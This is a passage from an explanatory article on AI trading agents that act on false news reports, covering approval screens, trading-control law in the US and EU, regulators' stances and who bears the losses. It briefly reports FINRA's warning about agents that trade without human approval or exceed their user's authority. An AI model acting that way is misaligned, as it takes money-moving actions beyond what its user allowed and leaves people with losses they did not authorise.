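What the approver sees probably matters as much as how long they have to decide. If a story is false and the screen shows only the agent's summary ("chief executive arrested, recommend selling"), the approver has the same false information as the model and no way to check it. A useful screen would show the original item, its date and publisher, whether any other outlet has the story, and what share of the account the order would move.

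Public's customers approve only the plan, before an agent goes live. This is an even weaker check, because it lets the customer catch a badly written rule but not a false report that arrives three weeks later.

### What the law requires

American law already requires some of these limits. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to a market must have checks that block orders above preset credit or capital thresholds and reject orders that are clearly erroneous in price or size, either individually or over a short period. The broker must keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control. The SEC's case against Knight Capital was the first under this rule.

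The rule protects the market and the broker's own finances, so its thresholds can be far above what is sensible for one customer. An order for $16,000 of Apple shares from an account with $20,000 of buying power passes all of these checks. Many retail brokers also send orders to wholesale trading firms instead of an exchange, and the duty may then fall on the wholesaler.

The European Union sets more detailed requirements for algorithmic trading in MiFID II, its main law on investment services, and in a technical standard known as RTS 6. An investment firm must test its algorithms before using them, cap the value and volume of orders, monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a set number of automated executions of the same strategy and keeps it off until a designated member of staff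 turns it back on. This is close to the cumulative limit in the $20,000 example, but it depends on the number of executions, regardless of whether anyone has confirmed the news.

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include a language model that sets the timing or size of an order with little or no human involvement. But its duties for algorithmic trading fall on investment firms, and a private customer who runs an agent at home generally isn't one.

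Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

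In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that only the bank made the decision. An operator therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having one company's model issue the label and another company's software act on it. Adding a person who approves everything doesn't help much either, because European data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. Article 22 doesn't cover most news trading, because a label for Nvidia isn't a decision about an individual.

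The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Operators must assign oversight to trained people who can override or stop the system and who know that people tend to rely too much on its output. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading.

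Regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to trading agents:

- The SEC put firms' supervision of their AI tools, including those used in trading, among its examination priorities for the 2026 financial year. Wang and Saxena note that American lawmakers have begun to ask how it will supervise retail agents.
- FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report about agents that act without human approval or exceed their user's authority. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do and recording their decisions.
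- The FCA opened a review of AI in retail financial services in January 2026, led by Sheldon Mills, which also covers agents that act for customers. It was relying on its existing rules on consumer protection and managers' responsibility at the time.
- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, has taken the position that AI trading tools fall under existing oversight rules, according to Sikder.

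None of these statements tells a broker how much an agent may trade on one unconfirmed headline.

### Who bears the loss

In most cases the customer is answerable. 102.5 The Bone's *What happens to your money* (2026), an article by Matt Miczulski for the comparison site Finder, reviews the published terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for trades that their agents make, and the company doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. Public makes the customer responsible for deciding whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions before activating it. SoFi's partner Composer treats the customer as the final decision-maker on every trade.

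The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer when an American broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover a fall in a share's value or a trade the customer didn't intend, though investors may expect it to.

Robinhood requires a separately funded account for connected agents, which limits total losses to what the customer put in, as long as the agent can't borrow or use derivatives. The company also notifies the customer of each trade, and its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. That comparison could be important in a dispute, because a customer who wrote "never put more than 5% in one share" and ended up with 80% in one has a better complaint than a customer who wrote "make me money", although even the better complaint doesn't oblige the broker to pay.

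A broker is more exposed to liability when its own systems fail, such as when it advertises a spending limit but doesn't apply it. Regulators can also fine a broker with inadequate controls. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million, and British regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million. But a customer who wants compensation usually needs to make a separate claim.

The model's developer is further removed, since it didn't choose the trade or the size of the account, and its terms of service typically exclude losses of this kind. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product from December 2026, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not money lost on a bad trade. The question of liability hardly arose in the Lobstar Wilde case, because Pash had built the agent himself and owned the wallet.

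Whoever writes a false report is the most obvious person to blame. Spreading false information to move a share price is already illegal in the United States and the EU, whether people or programs believe it. But it can be hard to find the writer and recover the money. American police caught the man who wrote the false Emulex press release of 2000 within days, and he went to prison. He had made about $240,000 from the hoax, while other investors had lost around $110 million, so he could never have repaid them. Someone who posts from an anonymous account in another country may never face a claim.

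Some companies want to spread the loss through insurance. Fortune (2026) describes the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source scheme from T54 Labs that would give agents' transactions something like the escrow, insurance and clearing houses of ordinary finance. T54's founder, Chandler Fang, argues that the financial system currently has no option but to pass all liability back to a human. The terms that Miczulski reviewed largely support his claim, although Fang is promoting a product. An insurer would first need to know how often agents make expensive mistakes and how large the losses can get. Caps would largely determine the size of the losses, and brokers already hold many of the records needed to estimate how often they occur.
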